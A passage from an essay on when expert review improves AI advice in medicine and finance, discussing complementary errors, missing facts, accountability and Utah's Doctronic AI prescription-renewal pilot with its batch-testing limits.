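One reply to Emanuel is that a less accurate reviewer can still be useful if she knows the answers that the model gets wrong. The main evidence is Zöller and colleagues' (2025) study of 2,133 written cases, mentioned earlier, in which physicians and LLMs tended to make different errors. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* (analytica-world) reports that combining physicians and LLMs gave the most accurate diagnoses.

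That result supports combining answers, which is different from letting one doctor overrule the model. A physician with a veto has to work out whether she or the model is wrong in a given case, and the kidney specialists often couldn't. The models were also from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and newer ones may no longer make many of the errors that physicians could correct.

How much expert review helps depends heavily on how often the model errs. Suppose a physician knows the right answer in 80% of the cases a model gets wrong, and always recognises those cases. If the model errs in 10% of cases, she prevents 80 errors per 1,000 cases. If it errs in 1%, she prevents 8, and eight mistaken overrides would cancel out that benefit.

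A hospital could keep more of the benefit by dividing cases between the AI and clinicians. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI handle the cases where it is confident and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when the clinicians are unsure. This would prevent many mistaken overrides of correct answers, but it requires the model's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy, which is not true of current LLMs.

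### Facts the model was not given

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic exception to trusting a formula. If the formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the prediction. A financial adviser is in the same position if she remembers that her client is about to buy a house and the model's advice doesn't account for it.

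Written cases mostly leave out this advantage because they give the physician and the model the same facts. Trials in which the model outperforms the physician may therefore underestimate what a professional adds in practice. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI* cites a study of real clinic visits in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's, perhaps partly because the clinicians knew more about what the patient and clinic could manage.

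This reply can hold even if the model reasons at least as well as the expert, since even a perfect reasoner will go wrong without the relevant facts. But it depends on the model not having those facts, so the expert's advantage will shrink as assistants gain access to records and question clients themselves. She also doesn't need a veto to use that advantage. She can tell the assistant about the house and ask again, which supplies the missing fact and leaves the judgement to the assistant.

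Experts can be too quick to think they know a decisive fact that the model has missed. An adviser who overrides a recommendation because a client "seems cautious" may have a real insight or little basis for the decision. Under the test that Campagner and colleagues set out, her overrides must be right more often than wrong. A firm can check this by recording each override, the reason for it and the outcome.

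### Someone to answer for the advice

Clients may want a person to be responsible for the advice even if that person doesn't make it more accurate. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports that the presence of a clinician raised US adults' likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%. But the AI's accuracy mattered more to respondents than any other factor in the survey, so some might give up the clinician if they learned that her review made the advice worse.

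Someone would still need to be accountable however accurate the model became, but that does not justify reviewing every case. A firm can accept responsibility for its system, insure against mistakes and employ someone to handle complaints without letting that person change each answer. Holding a reviewer liable for decisions she can't improve would make her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

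### Services that act without review of each case

Utah has begun to test such an arrangement. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI service called Doctronic. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

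According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a Doctronic patient picks a medicine, answers a few questions and pays $4. For each group of medicines, the company's physicians check the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system handles requests alone and refers them to a clinician only when its own rules require it. Doctronic therefore uses batch testing, a limited list of drugs and rules for referring difficult cases in place of a doctor's review of each request.

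Reviewing the batches can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If the physicians found no errors in the first 250 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 1,250 requests with no errors found, the limit would be about 0.24%, or 0.4% if the physicians catch only 60% of errors. Millions of people renew prescriptions, so even an error rate this low could harm many patients.

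From January to September, Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If all the reviewed renewals were among those the AI completed, these 13 made up more than 2% of completed renewals. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Nobody has published the equivalent rate for ordinary renewals by doctors, so we cannot tell whether the AI is better or worse than the review it replaces.

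The rules for calling in a clinician have a gap that more testing of the model won't fix. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests to be used safely. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no evidence in the public documents that the system can access a patient's test results. If it can't, it won't detect an abnormal result, so it won't refer the case to a clinician.

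It is also less clear who is responsible than when a doctor signs the prescription. The company carries malpractice insurance, but its terms cap damages and deny that the service creates a physician-patient relationship. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical board wants the pilot halted. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, said he often finds that patients' medical history or situation has changed when he sees them after six months. A short questionnaire may miss such changes, but so may a busy doctor who approves a renewal without seeing the patient.
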